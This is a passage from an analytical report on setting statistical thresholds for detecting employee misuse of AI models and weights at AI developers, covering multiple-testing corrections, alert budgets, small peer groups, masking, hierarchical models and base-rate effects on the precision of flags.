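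The Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. To keep the total at 0.135% across ten measures, the company allows 0.0135% for each, which moves the cut-off from 3 standard deviations to 3.64. This brings the number of false flags back to about 2.7 a day, but it misses more misuse. If a misuser averages four standard deviations above her colleagues on one measure and varies from day to day as much as they do, the original cut-off catches her on 84% of days and the corrected one on 64%.

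A stricter company might want no more than a 5% chance of any false flag in a day across all 2,000 people and ten measures. With 20,000 tests a day, that requires a cut-off of about 4.6, which would catch the same misuser on only 29% of days. This correction also depends even more on the shape of the curve than the original rule did. With the lognormal usage described above, about 0.7% of innocent people would exceed the cut-off on a single measure, roughly 3,000 times the intended rate.

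False-discovery-rate corrections control a different quantity, the share of flags that are due to chance. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure starts with each person's p-value, the probability that an ordinary member of the group would score at least as high. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with a limit that rises with rank:

limit = rank × target share ÷ number of tests

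With 2,000 people, one measure and a target of 10%, the first five limits are 0.00005, 0.0001, 0.00015, 0.0002 and 0.00025. Suppose the five smallest p-values are 0.00001, 0.00008, 0.00014, 0.0009 and 0.0012, and nobody further down the list is within their limit. The third person is the last one within their limit, so the company flags the top three. Bonferroni at the same 10% would apply the 0.00005 limit to everyone and flag only the first person.

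This extra leniency matters most when there are many real effects. With 2 misusers among 2,000 people, the limit has little chance to rise, and the procedure misses nearly as much as Bonferroni. A 10% false-discovery rate also doesn't mean that 90% of flagged people are guilty. An engineer whose queries rose because of a deadline counts as a correct discovery, since chance doesn't explain her score.

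### Starting from the alert budget

A company can avoid most of these calculations by flagging only as many people as its investigators can check. If one investigator has six hours a day and each check takes half an hour, the alert budget is 12 a day, and the company flags the people with the 12 highest scores. This top-k rule, where k is the budget, works with any distribution of scores, as long as the scores rank people in a useful order. Microsoft describes a similar approach in its security software, which ranks users by an "investigation priority" score and shows analysts those at the top.

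*ADSAGE* (Garchery and Granitzer, 2020) uses the same logic to test its detector. It assumes that an organisation investigates the k most suspicious users each day, and measures what share of that day's malicious users it would find. The average leaves out days with no malicious activity. That is reasonable for measuring detection, but everyone investigated on those days would be innocent, and at most companies such days would probably be the majority.

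A top-k rule always flags someone, because someone always has the highest score. If nobody at the example company misused a model for a month, a budget of 12 flags a day would still produce 240 flags over 20 working days. A rule that flags the highest 1% of current scores has the same defect. Staff couldn't reduce the number of flags by behaving better, because both rules compare them only with one another. A top-k rule can also flag too few people. If 50 people were misusing a model on the same day, the company would still check only 12.

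If the company instead sets the line at a percentile of past data and keeps it fixed, there may be nobody above it on a quiet day. The company could combine the two approaches by flagging at most 12 people a day, and only those above a fixed line. Investigators would then have nothing to check on some days, and managers shouldn't take that as a sign that the line is too high.

### Weighing a missed case against a wrongful investigation

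A cost-based threshold starts from the consequences of each error. Let p be the probability that a person is misusing her access, M the cost of missing her if she is, and W the cost of investigating her if she isn't. Leaving her alone has an expected cost of p × M, and investigating her has an expected cost of (1 − p) × W. The company should investigate when the first is larger:

p × M > (1 − p) × W, which means p > W ÷ (W + M)

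If a wrongful investigation costs $10,000 and a missed case costs $1 million, the threshold is about 1%, ten times the base rate at the example company. If a missed case costs $20 million, the threshold falls to 0.05%, half the base rate. Under this rule, the company would then investigate all 2,000 people before looking at any logs.

The simple formula gives this answer because it assumes that every investigation of a misuser succeeds and that investigators have unlimited time. If investigations uncover only half of real misuse, the company should use half of M. W should include the harm to the employee, which makes up much of it. A company that counts only its investigators' hours will set the threshold too low.

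The rule needs a probability, and a z-score is not one. *A Bayesian Correlated Equilibrium for Early Insider-Threat Detection* (2026) proposes converting a threat score into a probability with logistic regression, which fits a curve to past cases with known outcomes. An AI developer is likely to have few confirmed cases, so that curve would be mostly guesswork.

Requiring more evidence before each flag can lead to more innocent people being flagged if the system must still catch the same share of malicious insiders. *When Suspicion Adds Up* (2026) models detection with honeypots, which are decoys meant to attract people looking for something to steal. With the same set-up, a rule that required three stages of evidence made fewer false detections than a laxer rule. But the stricter rule needed a larger deployment to reach a 99% chance of catching a malicious insider, and the larger deployment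 added more false detections than the rule prevented. In one large configuration, the probability of flagging a given innocent insider was above 99.99%. The paper therefore recommends assessing the expected harm from both false flags and missed insiders, along with the detection rate.

### Cut-offs in published systems

Published cut-offs are hard to compare because each applies to a different score. Kausar and colleagues state theirs in full: 2.0 for an early alert and 4.0 for a confirmed one, on their weighted sum of evidence. These are not z-scores. The confirmed threshold also depends on the person's role and a trust score that starts at 0.7:

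threshold = 4.0 + role adjustment + 1.2 × (trust − 0.5)

An ordinary employee's threshold starts at 4.24. An administrator, whose adjustment is 1.2, starts at 5.44, so flagging the people with the most access requires the strongest evidence. Each alert that is confirmed to be false raises the person's trust by 0.05, which raises her threshold. This spares a busy engineer from repeated flags, but if an investigator wrongly clears a misuser, she becomes harder to flag again.

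The same study varied the cut-off in a simpler version of the system. Raising it from 3 to 7 increased precision from 35% to 46% and reduced the detection rate from 91% to 75%. Average detection time rose from 13 to 39 simulation steps. The simulated workforce had 8 malicious insiders among 42 people, so precision would be far lower at a company where misuse is rare.

Some cut-offs are harder to see because they are settings inside an algorithm. Kausar and colleagues set their isolation forest to treat 2% of its data as outliers, which works like a percentile rule. For one comparison method, they flagged the top 1% of scores and found fewer than 3% of the insiders. They leave the cut-off value for their peer comparison to the published code.

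In *Unsupervised User-Based Insider Threat Detection Using Bayesian Gaussian Mixture Models*, Bertrand, Desharnais and Tawbi (2022) flagged every person-day whose score passed a threshold, but did not state the threshold's value. In one run on simulated records from 1,000 employees, the system wrongly flagged 22,960 of 329,486 normal person-days, or about 46 per simulated day. They suggest that analysts use a graph of detection rate against false-positive rate to choose a threshold based on how much time they have. A company without confirmed cases of misuse could estimate how many flags each threshold would produce, but not how much misuse it would catch.

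Microsoft describes the threshold in Sentinel, its security monitoring product, as a configurable value for how unusual an event must be before it is flagged. That leaves the choice to the customer, who knows their own company's work better than Microsoft does but may know much less about statistics.

### When a cut-off goes out of date

A cut-off that works on one set of data can fail completely on another. Kausar and colleagues trained a classifier for suspicious emails on messages from the energy company Enron, where a cut-off of 0.98 worked best. On 2,000 synthetic emails from a different kind of workplace, that cut-off flagged nothing, while a cut-off of 0.002 flagged every message. A cut-off chosen using the new emails still flagged 94% of them, so the classifier itself needed retraining.

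At an AI developer, the data can change this much even if nobody changes workplace. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI tools, describes an OpenAI chart on which the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents was about $150 to $165 into July 2026 and roughly $600 by late August. Suppose the example company had the same medians and a constant log standard deviation of 1.9, and in July it set a threshold of about $13,300 a day to flag the highest 1% of staff. By late August, about 5% of staff would exceed it, so flags would rise from 20 to about 100 without any change in misuse. Emberson estimated in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* that usage by OpenAI's researchers had recently been doubling about once a month. At that pace, even a threshold set a month earlier could be too low.

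Comparing people with their peers on the same day corrects for a rise in usage that everyone shares, but not for one that reaches different groups at different times. According to OpenAI's *how agents are transforming work*, the company's average engineer had moved most of their usage to its coding agent by December 2025, while legal, finance and recruiting staff did so around April 2026. A company-wide threshold set in January would have reflected the engineers' habits and been wrong for the lawyers by May. Each group therefore needs its own threshold, updated on its own schedule.

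New restrictions can have the same effect as a launch. In August 2026, after preliminary evidence that its Astra model might have critical cyber capabilities, OpenAI restricted the model to more secure research environments. In the workloads OpenAI analysed, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59% in the following week, and the allocation to other models rose by 17%. A company that sets a separate threshold for each model could then flag people who had only moved their work to another model.

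A reorganisation can move the line too. If a team's members average 400 queries a week with a standard deviation of 60, its line is at 580. If the company then merges it with an equally large team that averages 2,000 with a standard deviation of 300, the combined group has a mean of 1,200, a standard deviation of about 830 and a line near 3,700. Someone from the first team could then send five times her usual number of queries without being flagged.

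A company should therefore recalibrate its threshold after each launch or reorganisation, but not simply raise it until the alerts stop. If it uses only data from launch week, any misuse that week will count as normal. Microsoft lets Sentinel customers test a new threshold and compare its results with the old one's before switching. An AI developer could do the same and have an investigator check a sample of the people whom only the old threshold flags.

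## What goes wrong when the peer group is small?

Peer comparison is least reliable for some of the people an AI developer has most reason to monitor. Companies restrict access to sensitive assets, such as helpful-only models or the weights, so the people who have it probably have only a few colleagues doing the same work. In a group that small, the three-standard-deviation rule either cannot flag anyone or flags innocent people far too often, depending on how the software applies it.

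Suppose six people at the example company test a helpful-only model for biological risks. In one week, five of them open 32, 37, 40, 43 and 48 restricted documents, and the sixth, a virologist, opens 60.

### A cut-off nobody can reach

If the software includes the virologist when it calculates the group's mean and standard deviation, her z-score is 1.7. That looks reasonable, since 60 isn't far above 48. But if she had opened 6,000 documents, her z-score would have been only 2.04, and opening even more would not have raised it further. Her own count inflates the standard deviation, which puts a ceiling on her score:

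largest possible z-score = (n − 1) ÷ √n

Here n is the number of people in the group, including her. The highest score occurs when her n − 1 colleagues all have the same value and she exceeds it by some amount d:

1. The group's mean is d ÷ n above her colleagues' value, so she is d × (n − 1) ÷ n above the mean.
2. The squared distances from the mean add up to d² × (n − 1) ÷ n. Dividing by n − 1 and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of d ÷ √n.
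3. Her distance divided by the standard deviation is (n − 1) ÷ √n.

The d cancels out, so her score is the same however extreme she is. Any variation among her colleagues increases the standard deviation and lowers her score.

| People in the group | Largest possible z-score |
|---|---|
| 5 | 1.79 |
| 6 | 2.04 |
| 10 | 2.85 |
| 11 | 3.02 |
| 12 | 3.18 |
| 20 | 4.25 |

A cut-off of three can therefore never flag anyone in a group of ten or fewer. The engineer who sent 6,000 queries was on a team of twelve, and her score of 3.2 was almost the maximum for a group that size. Shiffler, who published the bound in *Maximum z scores and outliers* (1988), pointed out that with a cut-off of four, no value in a small data set can count as an outlier. By his formula, a score above four is possible only in a group of at least 18 people.

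The software gives no warning when a group is too small for anyone's score to reach the threshold for a flag. *Multiple Outliers in Small Samples* (Chamness and Traylor, 2016) describes a search for failing disks at the data storage company EMC, covering more than 45,000 groups of 14 disks. No disk scored above 3.474. That is the highest score mathematically possible in a group of 14 (13 ÷ √14), but the team that supplied the data thought the disks' physical limits explained it. A security team could make a similar mistake by treating a year without flags on the company's smallest teams as evidence that nobody on them had misused anything.

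### False alarms when the software leaves the person out

The usual fix is to leave the person out when calculating the group's mean and standard deviation. StatPoint's *Outlier Identification* (2005), a guide to statistical software, recommends this, particularly for small samples. The virologist's five colleagues have a mean of 40 documents and a standard deviation of 6.04, so her 60 documents put her 3.3 standard deviations above their mean.

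On a normal curve, about 1 innocent person in 2,000 would score that high. The real chance is about 1 in 50, because five people are too few to estimate the mean and standard deviation accurately. The calculation assumes that all six counts come from the same normal distribution, with an unknown standard deviation σ:

1. The average of five colleagues is itself uncertain, with a variance of σ² ÷ 5. The virologist's distance from it has a variance of σ² × (1 + 1/5), or a standard deviation of σ × √1.2, which is 1.095σ.
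2. The software doesn't know σ, so it uses the standard deviation of the five colleagues, which is less than half of σ about 9% of the time. Student's t-distribution allows for this. With five colleagues, it has 4 degrees of freedom, one fewer than the number of people in the estimate.
3. A cut-off of 3 sample standard deviations corresponds to t = 3 ÷ 1.095, or 2.74. The chance that an innocent person exceeds it is 2.6%, about 19 times the intended 0.135%.
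4. To bring the rate back to 0.135%, t has to be 6.62, according to a table from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2015). The cut-off is then 6.62 × 1.095, or about 7.3 sample standard deviations.

If all 2,000 people at the example company worked in teams of six, a cut-off of three would produce about 52 false flags each time the company ran the test, instead of 2.7. The problem shrinks as the group grows:

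| Colleagues in the comparison | Innocent people above three standard deviations | Cut-off that restores 0.135% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6.1% | 22.2 |
| 5 | 2.6% | 7.3 |
| 10 | 0.94% | 4.3 |
| 20 | 0.43% | 3.5 |
| 50 | 0.23% | 3.2 |

Neuropsychologists have the same problem when they compare one patient with a few healthy volunteers. *A taste for words and sounds*, a case study of someone who tastes words, warns that z-scores exaggerate how abnormal a person is when the comparison group has fewer than 50 members. It used a t-test that the psychologists Crawford and Howell had adapted for comparing one person with a small group.

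The higher cut-off restores the false-positive rate but misses most misuse. The misuser from the earlier example averages four standard deviations above her colleagues. With five colleagues and a cut-off of 7.3, the company would catch her only about 15% of the time, instead of 84%. Including her in the group's average and standard deviation and lowering the cut-off would not help, because in a team of six, a cut-off of 1.95 with her included flags exactly the same people as a cut-off of 7.3 with her left out.

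These figures are probably optimistic for AI developers, because model usage has a longer tail than a normal distribution. The 2.6% is also an average over many teams. If a team happened to have an unusually uniform week when the company set its baseline, the software could flag its members repeatedly until someone updated the baseline. Lin warned that small peer groups can be expected to trigger alerts more often than large ones.

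### When one outlier hides another

Leaving the virologist out of the calculation does not remove her colleagues' extreme values. Suppose the colleague who opened 48 documents had instead opened 600 because he was moving an old archive. The five colleagues would then have a mean of about 150 and a standard deviation of about 251, and the threshold for flagging the virologist would rise from 58 documents to about 900. This effect is called masking, and the colleague who causes it may have done nothing wrong. Statisticians have written about masking since at least 1974, according to the short history in *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (2024).

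Masking is worse when several members of a group misuse their access together. Chamness and Traylor extended the ceiling on z-scores to k equally extreme people:

largest possible z-score = √[(n − 1)(n − k) ÷ (n × k)]

If a second engineer on the team of twelve had also sent 6,000 queries, both would have scored 2.1 instead of the 3.2 that the first engineer scored alone. A cut-off of three can flag two equally extreme people only if the group has at least 21 members, and three people only if it has at least 31. If their activity is unequal, the most extreme person can score above the maximum for equally extreme people, but the least extreme cannot. Chamness and Traylor say that flagging five outliers with a cut-off of four requires a group of 55, but their own formula gives 86, so 55 appears to be an arithmetic error.

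Some tests look for several outliers at once. NIST's *Generalized ESD Test for Outliers* describes a procedure that removes the most extreme value, recalculates the scores and repeats this up to a chosen number of times. In its example of 54 values, a test for one outlier finds none, because the highest score (3.118) is below the cut-off (3.158), but a test for up to ten finds three. The procedure's cut-offs are reasonably accurate only from about 15 values upwards, so it wouldn't suit a team of six. Tests for a fixed number of outliers can also make the opposite error, called swamping. NIST's *Extreme Studentized Deviate Test* explains that a test for two outliers may report two when there is only one, which at an AI developer would mean flagging an innocent colleague.

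No comparison within a team works if most of its members are misusing their access, because their activity then becomes the standard. Even if only three of six people are equally extreme, none of them can score above 0.91. The company would have to compare the whole team with other teams or with the team's own past activity.

### Borrowing information from outside the team

**Merging similar teams** gives each person more peers, but it can hide misuse if the teams do different work. Suppose six biological-risk testers average 40 virology questions a week, while six people who test for hacking risks average 2. A hacking tester who suddenly asked 40 would be less than one standard deviation above the merged average. The company could compare people across both teams on measures where the teams are similar, such as working hours, and within each team on the subjects of their requests.

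A company can partly merge a small peer group with a larger one by giving more distant colleagues less weight. *Facade* (2024) describes a Google system for detecting insider threats that gives colleagues who share only a more senior manager half the weight of those who share a direct manager. The system uses these weights to help infer a person's role, but a company could also use them to calculate a peer average. With five close colleagues at full weight and 20 more distant ones at half weight, that average would be about as precise as one from 22 equally weighted people, provided the distant colleagues do similar work.

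A company can check whether the choice of group affects the result by comparing each person with both the small group and the merged one. *Implicit Extraversion Face–Trait Judgements in Developmental Prosopagnosia*, a 2026 study of people with lifelong difficulty recognising faces, compared its participants with volunteers of a similar age and with volunteers of all ages. Both comparisons classified the participants the same way. If the two comparisons gave different results for an engineer, the investigator would know that the flag depended on whom the company counted as her peers.

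A company can also keep each team's own average and pool only the estimates of spread. With ten teams of six, the pooled estimate would have 49 degrees of freedom instead of 4, and the cut-off for a false-positive rate of 0.135% would fall from 7.3 to about 3.5. The company would then catch the misuser about two thirds of the time, instead of 15%. But this assumes that people vary equally on every team. If one team's work is more irregular, its members will get most of the false flags.

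Robust statistics deal well with masking. The virologist's median-based score is 4.5 whether her colleague opened 48 documents or 600. However, the median absolute deviation of five people can be very small by chance. If her colleagues had opened 38, 40, 40, 41 and 55 documents, and she had opened 48, her median-based score would be 5.4, well above the common cut-off of 3.5. The software would flag her even though one colleague had opened more documents.

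Iglewicz and Hoaglin (1993), in *How to Detect and Handle Outliers*, argue that much looser rules are acceptable when the purpose is to investigate a value rather than discard it. That supports using a sensitive rule on a small team if the check is quick and discreet, but much less so if the check begins with confiscating an employee's laptop.

A longer time window adds person-days but no people. Five colleagues over 20 working days produce 100 person-days, but each person's days resemble one another. If the correlation between two days from the same person is 0.5, the 100 person-days estimate the group's average about as precisely as 10 independent ones would. Short bursts also become harder to see. If someone downloads ten times her usual amount on one day, her total for 20 days rises by only 45%.

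**Hierarchical models** can help with a small team as they do with a new employee, this time by pulling the team's estimate towards the company's, which statisticians call shrinkage. Suppose the average team at the example company opens 49 restricted documents per person each week. People on the same team typically vary with a standard deviation of 9, and team averages vary with a standard deviation of 4.5. For the virologist's team, the calculation is:

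1. The weight on the team's own average is again n ÷ (n + k), but n is now the number of colleagues and k is the variance within teams divided by the variance between them. Here k is 81 ÷ 20.25, or 4, so the weight is 5 ÷ 9, or 0.56.
2. The expected count is 0.56 × 40 + 0.44 × 49, or 44 documents.
3. The spread is also a compromise. The five colleagues provide 4 degrees of freedom and a variance of 36.5. If the company counts its own variance of 81 as worth 20, the combined variance is (4 × 36.5 + 20 × 81) ÷ 24, or about 73.6, and its square root is 8.6.
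4. The expected count is itself uncertain by about 3 documents. Combining this with the spread gives √(8.6² + 3²), or 9.1.
5. The line for flagging is 44 + 3 × 9.1, or about 71 documents.

The virologist's 60 documents triggered a flag when the line was 58, but they no longer do. If she had opened 80, the model would have flagged her, while a cut-off of 7.3 sample standard deviations, or 84 documents, would have missed her. The false-positive rate at the new line would be about 0.3%, above the intended 0.135%, because the spread is still an estimate.

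Shrinkage does badly when a team differs from the rest of the company. Suppose each member of another team of six has to open about 90 documents a week. The model would pull their expected count down to about 72 and set the line near 99. With a standard deviation of 9, roughly one in six members would cross the line each week just by doing their work. The company could reduce the error by pulling the team's estimate towards similar teams instead of the whole company, but then it would have to decide which teams are similar.

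There is little evidence yet that hierarchical models solve this problem in practice. Hawryluk and colleagues tested theirs on the Windows logins of 7,504 people at a large company. Grouping people and allowing for the time of day and week reduced the share of observations that triggered an alert from 1.10% to about 0.6%. Adding the hierarchical layer changed the alert rate by at most 0.01 percentage points. The groups in the staff directory averaged more than 600 people, so there was little need to borrow information. The researchers had no record of real attacks, so they could not tell whether the remaining alerts were the right ones.

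### People with no real peers

Some people have no suitable peer group of any size. Senior managers such as a head of research, a chief lawyer and a finance director have little work in common, so an investigator can learn almost nothing from a difference between their logs and the chief executive's. Whoever reviews the logs may also report to the chief executive, and no statistical method can correct for that.

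A sole specialist poses a different problem, because she has no teammates to be compared with. If the example company employed only one virologist, a hierarchical model would give her team's average a weight of zero. Her expected number of virology questions would then be the company's average, which is close to zero, and she would exceed it every week. Her own past is a better standard for noticing changes, and her written assignment is better for judging whether she needed a particular document.

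New hires can often be compared with people who joined other teams in earlier months. *Facade* uses a person's job family and length of employment as inputs. A company that hired 40 engineers last year could compare a new engineer's third week with each of theirs, even if her own team has only six people. The company would need to adjust for growth in model use, since last year's hires probably sent far fewer queries. Hierarchical models are supposed to help with new users too, but the test by Hawryluk and colleagues excluded anyone with fewer than ten observations in the first 20 days, so it provides little evidence that they do.

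An engineer who changes teams is like a new hire for a few weeks, except that a peer group built from shared meetings and code reviews will still contain many of her former colleagues. The company could suspend peer-based flags for her during those weeks, but it would still need some check on what she accesses, because people often gain new permissions when they move.

A company should not use peer comparison when it cannot find at least ten or so people who do comparable work, even after merging teams, or when it suspects that much of a team is involved in the misuse. Peer comparison is also the wrong tool when a single action would be serious enough to justify a check every time. Such checks are practical in small groups. If six people are allowed to copy model weights and each does so twice a month, an investigator can compare all 12 copies each month with the approved requests, without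 working out which of the six is unusual.

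## How likely is a flagged person to have misused anything?

At a company where misuse is rare, a flagged person is probably innocent, even if her peer group is large and the cut-off suits the data. Suppose the example company's system flags 80% of misusers and 1% of innocent people each month. If 2 of the company's 2,000 people are misusers, the system flags an average of 1.6 misusers and about 20 innocent people a month, so about 7% of the people it flags have misused anything.

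### Bayes' rule for flags

The 7% comes from Bayes' rule, which combines three rates:

precision = (b × d) ÷ [b × d + (1 − b) × f]

Here b is the base rate, d is the detection rate and f is the false-positive rate. The top of the fraction is the share of all staff who are flagged misusers, and the bottom is the share who are flagged at all. At the example company, the fraction is 0.0008 ÷ (0.0008 + 0.00999), or 7.4%.

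The same rule is easier to use in stages if it is written in odds:

odds after a flag = odds before the flag × (d ÷ f)

Before the flag, the odds that a given employee is a misuser are 1 to 999. The flag multiplies them by 80, which gives 80 to 999, again a probability of 7.4%. The flag is strong evidence, since it makes misuse 74 times as likely as it is for the average employee, but the probability before the flag was very low.

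The table changes one input at a time:

| Change | Correct flags a month | Wrong flags a month | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6 | 20 | 7.4% |
| Detection rate of 50% | 1 | 20 | 4.8% |
| Detection rate of 100% | 2 | 20 | 9.1% |
| False-positive rate of 5% | 1.6 | 100 | 1.6% |
| False-positive rate of 0.1% | 1.6 | 2 | 44% |
| 1 misuser instead of 2 | 0.8 | 20 | 3.8% |
| 20 misusers instead of 2 | 16 | 20 | 45% |

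Perfect detection would raise precision only to 9.1%. Cutting the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.8% would have the same effect, because either change raises d ÷ f to 100. The false-positive rate could still fall well below 0.8%, but detection can't improve beyond 100%.

For half the flags to be correct, wrong flags have to be as rare as correct ones:

f = (b × d) ÷ (1 − b) = 0.0008 ÷ 0.999, or about 0.08%

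That allows 1.6 wrong flags a month instead of 20. A system with perfect detection could get away with 0.1%, which is hardly easier.

If the scores of misusers and innocent people both followed normal curves with the same spread, raising the cut-off until half the flagged people were misusers would reduce the detection rate from 80% to about 44%.

The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review of lie-detector tests for US government staff, gives an example of the same trade-off. The hypothetical workforce has 10 spies among 10,000 people, the same base rate as the example company, and the test is assumed to be more accurate than research supports for real ones. A threshold that catches 8 of the spies also flags 1,598 loyal employees, so its precision is 0.5%. A stricter threshold catches 2 spies and flags 39 loyal employees, so its precision is about 5%.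 It classifies more than 99.5% of people correctly but misses most of the spies.

### How flags accumulate over a year

A false-positive rate of 1% a month sounds small, but the company runs the test every month. If months were independent, the chance that an innocent person got at least one flag in a year would be:

1 − 0.99¹² ≈ 11.4%

That is 227 of the 1,998 innocent people. After two years it would be 428.

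Months, like days, aren't independent of each other, though, because the innocent reasons for a flag tend to last. The company still raises about 240 wrong flags a year, but they fall on fewer people than they would if months were independent.

Suppose 100 innocent people do unusual work and each has a 15% chance of being flagged every month, while everyone else's chance is about 0.26%. There would still be 20 wrong flags a month. Over a year, about 145 people would be flagged at least once, and about 26 of the 100 would be flagged three or more times. If everyone had the same 1% chance and the months were independent, 227 people would be flagged at least once, but the expected number of innocent people flagged three or more times would be less than one.

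This makes repeated flags easy to misread. An investigator who treats flags in three successive months as separate pieces of evidence will multiply the odds of misuse by 80 each time and conclude that misuse is 99.8% likely. But if all three flags have the same cause, such as an engineer's unusual job, the second and third add almost no evidence.

Missed cases repeat as well. If each month's result were independent, a misuser would have less than a 1% chance of avoiding a flag for three months in a row. But misuse that looks like ordinary work this month will probably look that way next month too, so the company can't count on catching her eventually.

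Recording why an investigator cleared someone would help the next investigator check whether that explanation still applies. But the company should not ignore later flags on that person, because the first investigator may have been wrong or the person's activity may have changed.

### Axelsson's argument and what has changed since

Security researchers have discussed this problem since at least 2000, when Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* applied Bayes' rule to software that looks for break-ins and abuse on computers. The base-rate fallacy is judging a test result without considering how rare the thing being tested for is. Axelsson argued that false alarms limit the usefulness of such software more than missed attacks do.

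His example is a small site with a couple of dozen users, whose computers produce 1,000,000 log records a day. He assumed two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records, so the base rate is 2 in 100,000 records. Even with perfect detection, only two thirds of the alarms would be correct at a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000. Lowering the detection rate to 70% would reduce that share only to 58%.

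A less demanding site might accept 100 false alarms a day. Axelsson grouped the records into 100,000 events a day, so that would be a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, and only about 2% of alarms would be correct. He expected a security officer to start ignoring all the alarms. He based this on research on operators in places such as power stations and paper mills, because he knew of no experiments on security staff.

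Axelsson then compared his requirement with published results. The anomaly detectors, which flag unusual activity much as peer comparison does, had false-positive rates at least ten times too high. Some detectors that looked for known attacks came close to meeting the requirement. He had results from only one study of anomaly detection, and he cautioned that nobody had proved the requirement impossible to meet.

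His limit of 1 in 100,000 doesn't transfer directly to the example company, which scores each person once a month and has a base rate 50 times higher than his. The base rate depends on the unit being scored. In Garchery and Granitzer's simulated records, about 1 in 100,000 person-days was malicious, but only about 1 in 1,000,000 events. If the example company scored each person every day, it would produce 40,000 scores in a month of 20 working days. Suppose each of the 2 misusers misused the model on three of those days. A detection rate of 80% and a false-positive rate of 1% would then produce about 5 correct flags and 400 wrong ones, for a precision of 1.2%. A customer can't interpret a vendor's claim of "1% false positives" without knowing what the 1% is a share of.

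Two decades after Axelsson's paper, Erbacher (2022) wrote in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* that the best false-positive rates had fallen only about tenfold in nearly twenty years, while the amount of data had grown by considerably more. His worked example suggests even less progress. It uses a false-positive rate of 0.37% from a 2018 system, which he notes is close to the best rate in a 1998 study, 0.31%.

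Erbacher applied the 0.37% false-alarm rate to 2.5 terabytes of incoming network traffic a day, a volume from 2011. Software that judged each packet separately would produce about 443,000 false alarms an hour. If an analyst can check 12 an hour, the organisation would need nearly 37,000 analysts on every shift. At the example company, applying the same rate to people once a month would produce about 7 wrong flags, and precision would be 18%. So the workload argument is much weaker for a system that scores people, although a rate measured on packets doesn't predict how well software can judge engineers.

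Some of that workload comes from repeated alerts. Erbacher cites a survey by the security company FireEye in which 37% of executives at large companies reported more than 10,000 alerts a month. Of those alerts, 52% were false positives and 64% were redundant. Merging alerts about the same event would save time without missing any misuse, but it wouldn't make a wrongly flagged person any less likely to be investigated.

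Erbacher also found that researchers use "false alarm rate" for several quantities. Some mean the share of innocent activity the system flags, while others mean the share of flags that are wrong. At the example company, the first is 1% and the second is 93% in the same month. He also rejects accuracy, the share of all cases a system classifies correctly. The example company's system is 99.0% accurate, but a system that never flagged anyone would be 99.9% accurate.

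Erbacher says his review is not a complete survey. Many of its examples came from the first five pages of a Google Scholar search in late 2019, so it does not show how well more recent systems perform. Better software could lower f, but Bayes' rule would still apply.

### How uncertain the base rate is

The example assumes that the company has 2 misusers. A real developer would have trouble measuring how many it has, because companies know only about the misuse they discover, and they discover some of it by luck.

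The US National Security Agency (2013) told a senator that it had confirmed 12 cases of intentional misuse of its surveillance systems since the start of 2003. Admissions or polygraph examinations revealed five of them. In one, an employee admitted in 2011 that he had looked up his girlfriend's phone number in 2004. Reviews of audit records found four cases, one of them within four days. Another employee had listened to women's phone calls for about five years before one of the women became suspicious and told someone. The count would have been smaller if a few people had kept quiet, and it excludes any misuse that nobody reported or detected.

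Google's dismissals give a rough rate of misuse at a large technology company. Google dismissed 18 people for security-related reasons in 2018, 26 in 2019 and 36 in 2020, according to Motherboard's *Leaked Document Says Google Fired Dozens of Employees for Data Misuse*. CPO Magazine's *Leaked Documents Indicate Google Fired Dozens for Data Misuse* puts the workforce at about 100,000, so the 2020 rate was roughly 0.04%. This rate leaves out people who received only a warning or training and those Google never caught. It may also include people who were careless rather than malicious.

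The base rate for a given month depends on how long each case lasts as well as on the annual rate. If the 36 people whom Google dismissed in 2020 each misused their access for one month, an average of 3 were doing so at any time, compared with 36 if they all did so throughout the year. The example company's assumed 2 misusers looks high by comparison. If they were different people every month, 24 people would misuse the model in a year, or 1.2% of staff, which is more than thirty times Google's rate of dismissal.

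Industry surveys can make insider misuse seem common. *AnyThreat* (Haidar, Gaber and Kovalchuk, 2018) quotes one in which 90% of organisations felt vulnerable to insider attacks and 53% of respondents reported attacks in the past year, typically fewer than five. Companies that sell monitoring software often pay for such surveys, and they benefit from alarming results. The 53% is also a share of organisations, not people. If a company of 2,000 people had four attacks a year, each by a different person and lasting a month, the base rate at any given time would average only 0.017%.

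An AI developer with few confirmed cases can't learn much about its base rate from its own record. Suppose the example company normally uncovers half of all misuse and confirms no cases in a month. Even if the true average were 6 misusers a month, it would have about a 5% chance of confirming none, so it can't confidently rule out a base rate of 0.3%. More months without a case would narrow the range of plausible base rates only if the company knew what share of misuse it uncovers, and it can't observe that share.

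With a detection rate of 80% and a false-positive rate of 1%, these assumptions lead to very different conclusions about a flagged person:

| Assumption | Base rate in a given month | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Google's 2020 dismissals, each case lasting a month | 0.003% | 0.2% |
| Four attacks a year among 2,000 people, each lasting a month | 0.017% | 1.3% |
| Google's 2020 dismissals, each case lasting all year | 0.036% | 2.8% |
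| The example company | 0.1% | 7.4% |
| A company with no confirmed cases that can't rule out 6 misusers | 0.3% | 19% |
| A research test group with 12 insiders among 80 people | 15% | 93% |

The last row is a group of IT administrators in the simulated data that Haidar and colleagues used. Their other two groups had 17 malicious insiders among 300 people and 22 among 298. Misuse was even more common in the simulated workforce that Kausar and colleagues used in 2026. Researchers need enough misuse to measure detection, but precision in such a test is almost no guide to precision in a real workforce. With the same software and the same error rates, about 93% of flagged people in the test group would have misused something, compared with about 7% at the example company.

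An AI developer should therefore calculate precision for several plausible base rates and check whether its response to a flag would be reasonable at the lowest.

### What a flag can justify

A flag with a precision of 7% is still useful. If the example company's investigators checked 22 people at random each month, they would find a misuser about once every four years. If they instead checked the 22 people the system flags, they would find one or two misusers a month, provided the checks worked.

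*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* explains that acting on every computer security signal wastes effort because most are false, but ignoring signals makes the detection system pointless. As a compromise, it proposes a "waiting-time" policy for responding to signals. Waiting can provide more evidence with little harm when someone's query count is high, but it is a poor choice when someone seems to be copying model weights, because the copy may be complete before the next signal.

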